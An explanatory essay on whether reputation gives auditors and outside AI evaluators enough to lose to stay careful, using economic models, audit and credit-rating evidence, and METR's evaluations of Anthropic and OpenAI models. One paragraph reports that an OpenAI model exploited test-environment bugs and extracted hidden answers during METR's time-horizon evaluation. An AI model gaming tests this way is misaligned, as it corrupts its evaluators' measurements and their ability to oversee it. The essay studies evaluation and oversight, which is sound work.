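# Reputation as a bond for auditors and AI evaluators, and whether it is large enough when the harm could be catastrophic

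## What does it mean for a reputation to act as a bond?

A reputation acts as a bond when its owner would lose something valuable if other people found out that it had done bad work. It works like the deposit a builder may leave with a client, who keeps the money if the building turns out to be defective. An audit firm leaves no deposit, but as long as investors trust it, it can expect years of profitable work, and a scandal could take most of that work away. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) gave the idea its standard form. The paper traces it back to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal or greater skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Accounting researchers have since applied the idea to auditors. It also applies to the newer field of outside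 organisations that test advanced AI models, where the harm that a careless tester misses could be far larger than anything the tester owns.

The bond matters because the people who rely on an audit or a model evaluation cannot see how careful the work was. They see a conclusion and some account of the method, but not the invoice that no one checked or the experiment that someone ran twice and should have run fifty times. An evaluator can save money by skimping, or keep a client happy by softening a finding, and the published document may look the same as it would have after honest work.

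Conscience stops many people from doing this. Klein and Leffler deliberately leave it out of their model, in which managers want wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. This is too bleak a description of most auditors, and probably even more so of a charity whose staff joined to prevent catastrophes. But it is the right assumption for finding out how much the bond can do by itself.

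### Who checks, who pays and who relies

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines the accounts that a company's managers have prepared. The auditors test a sample of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and question the managers' estimates. They then give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to sway an investor's decision. For example, Deloitte, one of the Big Four firms (with EY, KPMG and PwC) that audit most of the world's largest companies, has audited Microsoft since 1983. Microsoft pays the fee, so Deloitte may have to criticise the company that pays it. The people who rely on the opinion are mostly shareholders, lenders and prospective investors, who never see the auditors' working papers.

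An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or checks its claims about safety. One example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis.

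METR relies mainly on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses free tokens from them (the units developers use to measure model usage). But the developer controls access, and often what the evaluator may publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative.

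A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White also accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

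Publishing everything is not realistic, even if these particular redactions are too heavy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes that outside auditors with deep access verify developers' claims, much as accountants verify accounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting METR staff work with nearly the same access as employees: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. In both cases, the public has to take the evaluator's word for a lot.

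Even a reader with all the raw results would depend on the evaluator's judgment. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On many tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or extracted hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the figure that suited it, and few readers would have guessed that there were others.

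### A small sum

Suppose an evaluator takes in $10 million a year and could avoid $9 million of yearly costs by closing down. The remaining $1 million is its quasi-rent, the revenue above its avoidable costs, which it loses if its customers leave. Money it has already spent and cannot recover, such as on training staff, is not an avoidable cost.

A million dollars next year is worth a little less than a million today, since money in hand can earn interest. Present value is the name for what a future payment is worth now. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of $1 million every year without end, starting a year from now, has a present value of $1 million divided by 0.05, or $20 million. (Put $20 million in a bank at 5% and it yields exactly that income.)

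If the evaluator earns this $1 million a year only because people trust it, then its franchise value, the present value of the future earnings or support that trust brings in, is $20 million. The definition includes support because the reputation of organisations such as METR attracts donations, staff and access to models more than profits. The same $20 million is also the evaluator's reputational bond, the amount it would forfeit if somebody discovered bad work. The bond includes only income that depends on trust. If half of the $1 million came from clients who would stay through any scandal, perhaps because the law required them to hire someone and nobody else was available, the bond would be $10 million.

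Suppose the evaluator could save $3 million by cutting corners on a large job. If discovery were certain and every customer then left, it would lose $20 million, so even a wholly selfish manager would do the work properly. But suppose the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the bad work and traces it to the evaluator, is only one in ten. The expected loss then falls to $2 million, and cutting corners is profitable. Delay also reduces the loss, which is worth only about $12 million today if discovery is certain but comes ten years late.

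Klein and Leffler assume that customers share information freely, so if a firm cheats one of them, they all know by the next period. Even then, they found, the firm stays honest only if it is earning quasi-rents worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Their assumption fits audits much less well than hamburgers, one of their own examples, because anybody who eats a bad hamburger knows it. A careless audit of a company with honest accounts ends in the same clean opinion as a careful one, and quite possibly nobody ever learns the difference.

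### Signals, warranties and lawsuits

The word "bond" is a metaphor, and it can mislead. The evaluator loses the $20 million when customers and donors each decide to go elsewhere. No one holds the money, and no judge decides when it is forfeited. The money the evaluator loses does not go to the people its bad work hurt, though some may go to rival evaluators.

Economists also speak of signals, which show quality beforehand. A hard professional examination is a signal if incompetent people cannot pass it. A bond influences what evaluators choose to do, because they could lose something afterwards. It does not make them more able, so an evaluator with a great deal to lose may still not know how to test a model. The same thing can be both a signal and a bond. Klein and Leffler argue that heavy spending on advertising can be a favourable sign about a firm, because the firm can recover the money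 only through repeat sales. The advertising shows customers that the firm has something to lose. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with mechanisms for holding them to account. Earning accreditation would be a signal, and the chance of losing it would also add to the bond.

A warranty is a promise to repair or replace a product, or compensate the buyer, if the product fails, but enforcing that promise in court is costly. Klein and Leffler suggest that the threat of lost repeat business may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". A warranty would also suit an AI evaluator poorly, since most of the people a dangerous model might injure have bought nothing from the evaluator.

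In principle, a court can order a negligent auditor to compensate investors who were never its clients, provided that the law gives them a claim, they can prove it, and the auditor has the money. An auditor can lose its reputation without such proof if enough people believe its work was bad. Reputational loss is therefore quicker than legal liability but less accurate, since it can ruin a careful evaluator who was unlucky and spare a careless one who was lucky. In practice, the two threats tend to go together. A large audit firm has more future business to lose than a small one, and also more money for plaintiffs to pursue, so if large firms do better audits, that alone does not show which threat is responsible.

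### Giving way and skimping

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by keeping quiet about a breach at one of them. The paper defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor that finds 90% of breaches but reports only half of those, because it gives way to its clients, reports 45% of all breaches. So does an auditor that finds only half, because it does not look hard enough, but reports 90% of those. An investor who sees only the published opinions could not tell the two apart.

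Giving way means finding a problem and then dropping or softening it to please the client, who can reward this with future fees or, for an AI evaluator, future access. Skimping means doing too little work to find the problem, and its reward is the cost saved. Giving way tends to leave evidence, because somebody knew about the problem and may have mentioned it in a draft or an email. Skimping leaves little evidence. After a disaster, an investigator has to show that more work would have found the flaw, which is difficult when even careful evaluators miss things. Skimping is therefore probably harder to detect, so the same bond will deter it less.

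At least one AI evaluator has acknowledged the pressure to give way to the companies it evaluates. In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the exercise. METR let any company withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing. It deserves credit for disclosing these choices, but outsiders cannot check whether it also left out stronger claims.

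There is also evidence on the other side. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey the report relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. These disagreements carry some weight because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, although they include only the findings that were published.

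A developer's veto is a separate problem, because the developer can use it to suppress a finding even when the evaluator stands firm. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but redacted nothing. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

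An evaluator skimps when it takes less care than its readers have reason to expect and doesn't tell them. Jurkovic and colleagues did not skimp in this sense, because they told readers that their review was "relatively lightweight" and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Readers can therefore give the result less weight.

### What the evaluator loses, what it gains and what others suffer

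Whether a reputation is a large enough bond depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: what the evaluator would lose if someone discovered its bad work, what it could gain by giving in to pressure or skimping, and the harm to everyone else. In the calculation above, the loss was $20 million and the gain was $3 million. Suppose the evaluator passes a model with a flaw that later causes $5 billion of damage.

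The selfish manager weighs a loss of $20 million, adjusted for the chance of discovery, against $3 million, and ignores the $5 billion in damage. The manager would make the same choice if the damage were $50 million or $5 trillion, as long as the chance of discovery and the resulting loss stayed the same. This may be tolerable when the concern is that an evaluator will give way to a client, because a bond that outweighs the client's favour is enough to keep the evaluator from burying what it has found, however small the bond is beside the harm. The size of the harm matters more for how carefully the evaluator looks, because it could always run another test. The number of tests worth running depends on how much harm they might prevent, and an evaluator that stands to lose at most $20 million has reason to stop long before the public would want it to.

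## Why would a price above cost keep a seller honest?

An evaluator has a reputational bond only if it earns more than its avoidable costs. In a competitive market, rivals normally undercut each other until that extra profit is gone, but Klein and Leffler argued that this does not happen when buyers cannot check quality before they pay. In such a market, a price equal to cost guarantees poor quality, and buyers who understand this will insist on paying more.

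### Why sellers cheat when price equals cost

In the model, buyers can recognise a product below some minimum quality on sight, but they must use it to learn whether it is any better. Every seller has the same technology, and better quality costs more to produce. Buyers know these costs and buy again at regular intervals. Once a firm cheats one buyer and the news spreads, buyers never again purchase anything from it that they cannot inspect first.

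Suppose an audit firm has 20 clients. A careful audit costs it $900,000, all of which it could avoid by not doing the work. A careless audit that looks the same from outside costs $500,000. If competition has pushed the yearly fee per client down to $900,000, an honest firm covers its costs and earns nothing more. A firm that skimps on every audit for one year saves $400,000 on each, or $8 million in all, and then loses every client. Losing them costs it nothing, because honest audits earned it no profit. Klein and Leffler conclude that at the competitive price a firm will always cheat, whatever quality it has promised.

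Buyers can work this out too, so they will assume that any audit sold for $900,000 is careless and will offer $500,000. Nobody is deceived, because everyone expects the minimum quality and gets it. But clients who would gladly have paid for a careful audit lose out, because they cannot find anyone they trust to do one.

### How large the premium has to be

If the fee rises to $1 million, the extra $100,000 is a price premium, the part of a price that exceeds the lowest average cost of producing the promised quality. Across 20 clients, it brings in $2 million a year. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth $20 million today ($2 million divided by 0.10), which is the firm's franchise value. Skimping for a year still saves $8 million, but the firm now loses $20 million if every client finds out and leaves. A premium of $40,000 per client would be just enough to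 offset the saving, since it would bring in $800,000 a year, worth $8 million today.

Klein and Leffler's own algebra is a little more complicated, because a higher price also makes cheating more lucrative. The cheat collects the premium for one period and, because its costs are lower, will want to sell more. Write H for the yearly quasi-rent of an honest firm, C for what the firm earns in its single period of cheating, and r for the interest rate. Honesty is worth H/r and cheating is worth C/(1 + r), so honesty pays when C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At 5% the right-hand side is 21, so a high enough price will meet this condition unless the cheat can expand its sales by more than 20 times the honest firm's output.

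An audit firm could not hire people that fast. Klein and Leffler's example of a product that fails the test is money. It costs almost nothing to print, so a private issuer could always gain by flooding the market, and they note that governments generally supply it instead. An evaluator that sold fully automated reports would be more like a private issuer of money than an audit firm is.

The necessary premium rises with the interest rate, because a firm that cares less about the future has less to lose. At 20%, the example's $2 million a year is worth only $10 million. The relevant rate covers the whole time between purchases, so the premium must also be larger for things people buy rarely. The premium also rises with how much of the quality buyers cannot check. If clients could recognise any audit that cost less than $700,000, skimping would save $200,000 instead of $400,000, and half the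 premium would be enough.

Klein and Leffler call the premium a kind of "protection money" that customers pay for honest work. If the premium is more than the work is worth to them, customers won't pay the price that would keep sellers honest, and the market supplies only the minimum quality.

### Where the profit goes

A business that reliably earns $2 million a year above its costs should attract competitors. They cannot win clients by charging less, because buyers in this model take a lower price as proof of lower quality. Klein and Leffler argue that competitors instead spend on things that appeal to customers but lose their value if the customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign with the firm's name on it, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. New firms keep entering until this spending uses up the whole value of the premium. A newcomer to the audit market would pay up to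 $20 million to establish a name that brings in $2 million a year. At $20 million, the return is 10%, which is no better than the money would earn elsewhere.

So an honest firm can make only a normal return over its whole life and still have $20 million to lose at any moment after it has spent the money. It behaves well to protect the income that the spending was meant to bring, since the money itself is gone whatever it does next. The spending has to be unrecoverable, because a firm that had put its $20 million into an ordinary office block could cheat, lose its clients and sell the building.

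Money sunk into production works the same way. Klein and Leffler mention machines that are hard to resell and skills of little use once customers have gone. A firm that has invested heavily in either needs a smaller premium to keep it honest, because it already has something to lose. They suggest that firms will sometimes choose a less efficient production method for this reason.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1983, reached a similar result without relying on spending on signs and carpets. In Shapiro's model, a seller's reputation is the quality it delivered last time. A newcomer has no record, so it must sell good work at the price of the worst work until buyers have seen its quality. If newcomers could charge more than that, anyone could enter the market, sell bad work at a profit for one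 period and leave.

Two conditions then fix the price. It must be high enough that an established seller does not want to cut quality and leave the market, and low enough that no more newcomers want to enter. Both conditions imply that the premium equals the interest rate multiplied by the difference in cost between good work and the worst that buyers would accept. For the audit firm that is 10% of $400,000, or $40,000. A newcomer spends $500,000 on a careful audit in its first year and loses $400,000 on it. Afterwards it earns $40,000 a year from that client, which has a present value of $400,000, so the premium only repays the cost of building the reputation.

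A reputation is an asset that cost money to build, so a firm's rate of return will look excessive to anyone who leaves that asset out of the calculation. Shapiro therefore warns against treating a high margin as a sign of market power.

In Shapiro's market, competition leaves the bond with no safety margin. The example's fee of $1 million would not last, because a newcomer could lose $8 million in its first year and gain an income worth $20 million. New sellers would bring the fee down to $940,000 and the bond down to $8 million, which is exactly what a seller saves by skimping for a year. That bond is just large enough if buyers have judged the chance of discovery correctly, and too small if they have overestimated it.

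### When discovery is uncertain

Both models begin by assuming that buyers always find out whether the seller cheated. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) drops this assumption for auditors. In its model, a company that needs a loan hires an auditor, who learns whether the company's condition is good or bad. If it is bad, the company can offer a bribe for a clean report. McLennan and Park note that such a bribe would be hard to recognise in practice because it could take the form of consulting work. An investigation takes place only if the company later fails. It reveals what the auditor knew, and an auditor who lied has to leave the industry.

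An auditor with a good reputation will therefore refuse any bribe smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the present value of its future fees. McLennan and Park write this threshold as (1 − p) × δf/(1 − δ), where p is the chance that a company in bad condition survives anyway, f is the yearly fee, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. At a 10% discount rate, δ/(1 − δ) is 10, so the future fees are worth ten times one year's fee. They assume that an audit costs nothing, which makes the whole fee a quasi-rent. When audits cost money, only the part of the fee above avoidable cost counts. If the audit firm with $20 million at stake has a client with a 30% chance of collapse, it will refuse any bribe below $6 million.

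The same reasoning covers skimping, with the money saved in place of the bribe. In general, a purely selfish evaluator does honest work only if

gain from bad work ≤ detection probability × franchise value.

This assumes that discovery destroys the whole franchise and that the evaluator cares only about the average outcome. A partner with most of their savings in the firm might be more cautious.

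If discovery is certain, the audit firm compares an $8 million gain from skimping with losing its $20 million franchise, and does its work properly. The same holds as long as the probability of detection is at least 40%. At 10%, the expected loss is only $2 million, so skimping is profitable. To keep the firm honest at that probability, the franchise would have to be worth $80 million, which requires $8 million a year above cost, or a premium of $400,000 per client instead of $100,000. Shapiro derived the same correction in a different way. If buyers may fail to observe quality, the interest rate in the premium formula has to be divided by the probability that they observe it.

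The smallest premium per client that keeps the firm honest depends heavily on both numbers:

| Discount rate | Discovery certain | 50% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 10% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| 20% | $80,000 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $8 million |

A client might accept a premium of $40,000 on an audit that costs $900,000 to perform, but is very unlikely to pay $4 million. When bad work is almost never discovered, the price that would guarantee good work is still finite, but it may be far more than the work is worth to the client.

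Delay has a similar effect. Under Shapiro's formula, if quality took five years to show instead of one, the necessary premium at a 10% rate would rise from $40,000 to about $244,000. If quality never showed, no premium would be enough. *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums* (Rao and Monroe, 1996) makes this point about credence goods, which are products whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A seller of credence goods can promise high quality and deliver low quality indefinitely. A clean audit of a company that never gets into trouble is close to a credence good.

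### How much the theory asks of buyers

A premium reassures buyers only if they know it exists. A firm that charges $1 million might spend $900,000 and have a lot to lose, or it might be inefficient and spend the full million. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) emphasises that buyers in the original model must know the seller's production costs. Klein and Leffler's answer is conspicuous spending, such as advertising, which Rasmusen and Perri's analysis partly supports. Such spending achieves nothing when the only problem is that sellers may cheat, but low-cost sellers have a reason to spend when sellers also differ in cost and buyers cannot tell them apart. Investors who read an audit report are in a worse position than the buyers in either model, because they neither negotiate the fee nor see how many hours of work it bought.

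Buyers also have to tell each other about bad work, and they often keep quiet. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites earlier research showing that buyers in online markets are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Rao and Monroe add that most sellers can break a promise and find new customers who have not heard about it. Klein and Leffler accept in a footnote that forgetful or new buyers make cheating more profitable, so the premium has to be higher. News of an auditor's bad work probably spreads better than this when a large client collapses, because newspapers and courts take an interest, but it spreads poorly otherwise.

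Audits and evaluations have a further difficulty of their own. In Klein and Leffler's model, cheated buyers punish the seller by going elsewhere, but a company with something to hide may be happy with a careless auditor. The punishment has to come from lenders and investors, who stop believing the auditor and so make its opinion worthless to the companies that pay for it. This is how McLennan and Park's model works. The soundest companies pay extra for a trusted auditor, because without one they would have to borrow on the same terms as weak companies.

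An honest seller also can't count on its customers staying. Rao and Monroe point out that the theory covers sellers who break their word but not buyers who do, although nothing compels a satisfied customer to return. This can shrink the bond a good deal. If a tenth of the audit firm's remaining clients left each year for reasons unrelated to quality, and it could not replace them, its franchise would be worth $9 million instead of $20 million, barely more than the $8 million it could save by skimping. If clients leave because the firm is strict, honest work itself reduces the bond.

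Klein and Leffler assume that nobody knows of a last period after which the firm will have no business to lose, and that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry under a new name, although its owners may go into another business. Shapiro uses a model to show that the second assumption can be relaxed if new names begin with no trust. A cheat who starts again as an unknown has to sell at a loss for as long as any other newcomer, which in the example costs $8 million, the same amount the cheating saved. The risk of cheating is greater if the old firm's partners can take their clients with them or buy a name that people already trust.

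A large bond can also encourage dishonesty. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (2010) presents a two-period model in which concern for reputation, the auditor's only motive, leads it to misreport. For example, an auditor that missed a fraud last year would expose its own failure by reporting the fraud now, and the more it has to lose, the stronger the temptation to say nothing. The evaluator is often best placed to discover its own mistakes, but the bond condition assumes that outsiders discover them.

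### Does the mechanism need a barrier to entry?

McLennan and Park disagree with Klein and Leffler about competition. In McLennan and Park's model, trusted auditors inherited their reputations from the past, and new firms can enter only the disreputable part of the market, where everyone knows auditors take bribes. The premium that trusted auditors can charge depends on how many of them there are. The soundest companies will pay the most for a trusted auditor. If trusted auditors expand, they have to attract companies that are less sure of their own accounts and will pay less, which lowers the premium for everybody. If the premium falls too far, it no longer outweighs a bribe, and the arrangement collapses. They found exceptions, but only under conditions they considered unrealistic.

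They thought this might be a problem in practice. One study they cite found that the eight largest firms' share of a sample of American audits rose from 51.8% in 1965 to 66.6% in 1980. Another, using a different sample, put the leading firms' share well above 80% between 1988 and 1999. Growth on this scale could erode the premium, although the figures do not show that it did.

The three models disagree less than they first appear to, because in all of them a newcomer cannot collect the premium immediately. In Klein and Leffler's model, anyone can enter by sinking enough money into a name, and in Shapiro's, anyone can enter by working at a loss for a while. McLennan and Park assume that investors will not revise their opinion of a newcomer however well it behaves. That assumption is probably too strict in general, but it fairly describes how hard it has been to join the few largest audit firms.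 If a new evaluator could become trusted quickly and cheaply, competition would erode the premium and established evaluators would soon have little to lose.

### Direct tests

Rao and Monroe reviewed the theory in 1996, fifteen years after it appeared, and found no systematic test of whether these premiums exist. They doubted that testing would be easy, because a researcher has to know both a product's true quality and what it cost to make. Later work has mostly tested parts of the argument, in markets quite different from auditing.

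The most direct measurement of a bond comes from Kenyan flower farms. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The value of relationships*, studied exporters who sell roses to regular foreign buyers without enforceable contracts. Prices at the Dutch flower auctions peak around Valentine's Day, so an exporter could gain by breaking its promise to a regular buyer and selling at auction. If it delivers anyway, the relationship must be worth at least as much as the profit it gave up. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* summarises the reasoning by saying that a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation the parties can resist. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that relationships became more valuable with age, and that their value limited how much the parties traded, as the bond condition predicts. But a buyer knows at once when roses fail to arrive.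 The study supports comparing the gain from cheating with future income where detection is practically certain, so it is a poor guide to careless audits.

Quality was much harder to see in the watermelon markets of a large Chinese city, where Bai (2025), in *Melons as Lemons*, found that sellers knew more than buyers about sweetness and that sweeter melons fetched no premium. In an experiment described on an early project page, Microsoft's *Melons as Lemons* (2015), Bai randomly introduced one of two labels in 40 of 60 markets, either a common sticker that sellers often counterfeited or a new laser-cut label. Buyers were slow to trust the stickers. The laser labels helped them learn which sellers were good and raised profits, but by less than the technology would cost a small seller. When the experiment ended, every market went back to its old ways. Bai blames both poor information and the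 small size of the sellers. A premium would have been worth having, but no single stall sold enough melons to cover the cost of building the reputation needed to earn it.

Klein and Leffler's argument requires buyers to refuse suspiciously low prices, and laboratory evidence casts doubt on whether they do. In *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2016) had people trade goods whose quality they could learn only after buying. Letting sellers compete on price made the market less efficient because buyers gave reputation too little attention. If real clients behave this way, careless sellers who charge less will take business from honest ones, and the premium will not survive.

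Credit ratings are the closest parallel to audits. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to default, the borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. If raters are careful because a good reputation brings future profits, a strong new rival should make them less careful by reducing those profits.

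Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings became less informative as competition from Fitch increased. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and where its share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were less closely related to bond prices. Standard & Poor's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

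One explanation is lower expected profits. Another is ratings shopping, in which borrowers favour whichever agency will rate them more highly. Becker and Milbourn found that the bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which is the opposite of what simple selection of bonds would produce. They could not observe the agencies' expected future profits, so the reputational explanation remains an inference.

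The finding is also in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So it is unclear whether competition makes raters more generous. Neither study measures the premium a rater earns or how large it would need to be to keep the rater honest.

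Even if a premium works, it may not be the best way to get careful work. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, reviewed the theory and concluded that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on what people are buying. In many situations, paying for results or improving the law would do more. Paying for results is difficult when nobody can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. McLennan and Park also note that investors would doubt the independence of an auditor who earned more for a favourable report.

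## Why might an auditor with many clients be harder to sway?

An auditor paid the same fee for any opinion can still earn more by pleasing the client, because a satisfied client will probably hire the auditor again. In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) explained why repeat business is profitable, and so why the threat of losing it might make an auditor give way. In the paper on auditor size from the same year, DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many other clients is better able to resist.

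### Why an existing client is worth keeping

A first audit should take more work than a repeat, because a new auditor has to find out how the client keeps its records, which of its controls work and where mistakes are likely. The client's staff also have to explain the business again. The current auditor can therefore charge more than a repeat audit costs, and no rival can profitably offer the client a better deal.

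The profit is a client-specific quasi-rent, which an auditor earns from one continuing client because replacing the auditor is costly. It differs from Klein and Leffler's price premium, which buyers pay to a seller they trust. An auditor with no special reputation can earn this quasi-rent because it already knows the client.

Rival firms can foresee these profits, and they compete for them when a client first looks for an auditor. In DeAngelo's model, they bid the first year's fee down below that year's cost, a practice that accountants call low-balling. Suppose that a first audit costs $1.1 million, a repeat costs $900,000, and the client will need an auditor for three years. Leaving out interest, the fees might look like this:

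| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable cost | $1.1m | $0.9m | $0.9m | $2.9m |
| Fee under open competition | $0.9m | $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.9m |
| Auditor's gain or loss | −$0.2m | $0.1m | $0.1m | 0 |
| Fee if the law bans first-year discounts | $1.1m | $1.1m | $1.1m | $3.3m |
| Auditor's gain or loss | 0 | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0.4m |

Under open competition, the auditor loses $200,000 in the first year and earns it back over the next two. A rival that took over after the first year would spend $1.1 million and then $900,000, so it could not beat the incumbent's price of $2 million for the two years. Arruñada (1999), in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, compares this with mobile phone companies, which gave telephones away because they expected large profits from customers who were tied to them.

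### Does the discount compromise the auditor?

Legislators and regulators have long distrusted discounts on first-year audits. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, trace the concern to a 1977 US Senate report and mention that China's finance ministry made rules against the practice in 2010. The main fear is that an auditor that takes a loss will be lenient until it recovers the money.

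DeAngelo answers that the loss is a sunk cost. At the start of the second year, the client might threaten to leave unless the auditor accepts an inflated profit figure. If the auditor refuses, it loses the $200,000 it would have earned in the second and third years. The $200,000 it lost in the first year is gone whatever it does. If the client had paid the full $1.1 million for the first audit, the auditor would have broken even that year, but it would still lose $200,000 by refusing. The client's power therefore comes from the later quasi-rents. Auditors offer the first-year discount to win those quasi-rents, and competition makes the two amounts equal, which is probably why people confuse them.

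Banning the discount could even make the threat larger. Arruñada points out that replacing the incumbent becomes more expensive when challengers can't offer a cheap first year. In the table, a challenger would have to charge at least $1.1 million in its first year, so the incumbent could charge that much too. The incumbent would then have $400,000 to lose at the start of the second year instead of $200,000. When Arruñada wrote, Austria, Belgium, Portugal, Greece and Italy restricted or prohibited such discounts.

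The argument depends on auditors ignoring past losses, and people often don't. A partner who persuaded colleagues to accept a loss on a new client may be anxious to show that it paid off. But Barua and colleagues found no sign of worse audits where the first-year fee was unusually low, based on later corrections to the accounts, warnings that a company might fail, adverse opinions on internal controls, and unusual accounting entries.

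Regulators also worry that a new auditor will skip necessary work if the fee does not cover it. This may happen at a firm that is short of cash. Otherwise, skimping on a given audit saves the same amount whatever the fee, so a wholly selfish auditor would be just as tempted if the fee were higher.

### Do auditors really discount the first year?

The evidence for first-year discounts is weaker than it looked until recently. Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 reported significant discounts, but many of these studies had compared the fee for part of a year's work with the fee for a whole year's. American auditors also review their clients' quarterly accounts, so when a company changes auditor in November, the old auditor has usually done some of the year's work. The company has to disclose only the new auditor's fee. In a sample of 3,102 changes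 of auditor between 2004 and 2015, 62% of the companies disclosed nothing about what they had paid the old auditor.

Once Barua and colleagues corrected for this, they found no discount in the new auditor's first full year, and the average company paid more than usual in the year of the change.

This result is weaker evidence against DeAngelo than it looks. Low-balling means charging less than the first audit costs, and that fee could still be higher than the fees in later years. If the first audit in the example cost $1.3 million, a fee of $1.1 million would be a low-ball bid, even though the client would pay only $1 million the next year. Researchers can see fees but rarely costs, and they cannot tell from fees alone whether an auditor low-balled.

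Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, raised a more basic objection. DeAngelo's argument assumes that later audits cost auditors less because they have learned the client's business, and nobody had shown that this saving was large. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) has since provided some evidence. It found that auditors put more effort into first-year audits than into later ones, but charged less for the first-year ones. The part-year problem is unlikely to explain this, because an auditor that arrived late in the year should have put in less effort as well as receiving a lower fee.

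The sample was unusual. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) notes that the data came from 2003 and that 80% of the 120 first-year audits were for former clients of Arthur Andersen, a leading firm that had just collapsed after the Enron scandal. A new auditor had good reason to check those accounts with extra care. The finding supports the learning curve, but I would not expect the same gap in effort after an ordinary change of auditor.

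DeAngelo's model can also work without much of a learning curve if clients find it costly to switch auditors, but it does require competition. Barua and colleagues cite a 1999 extension by Chan in which auditors specialise in different kinds of client. A specialist faces fewer serious rivals, so it may not need to offer a discount even though it expects to profit later.

Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, explained low-balling without assuming that first and repeat audits differ in cost. In Dye's account, a company that promises to overpay its auditor in later years gives it a reason to be accommodating in what it attests now, and competition for such a client would again drive down the first fee. This should work only if investors cannot see the fees, because they would distrust an auditor whose client was plainly overpaying it. Publishing audit fees should therefore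 end low-balling if Dye is right, but not if DeAngelo is, since publication does not make a first audit any cheaper.

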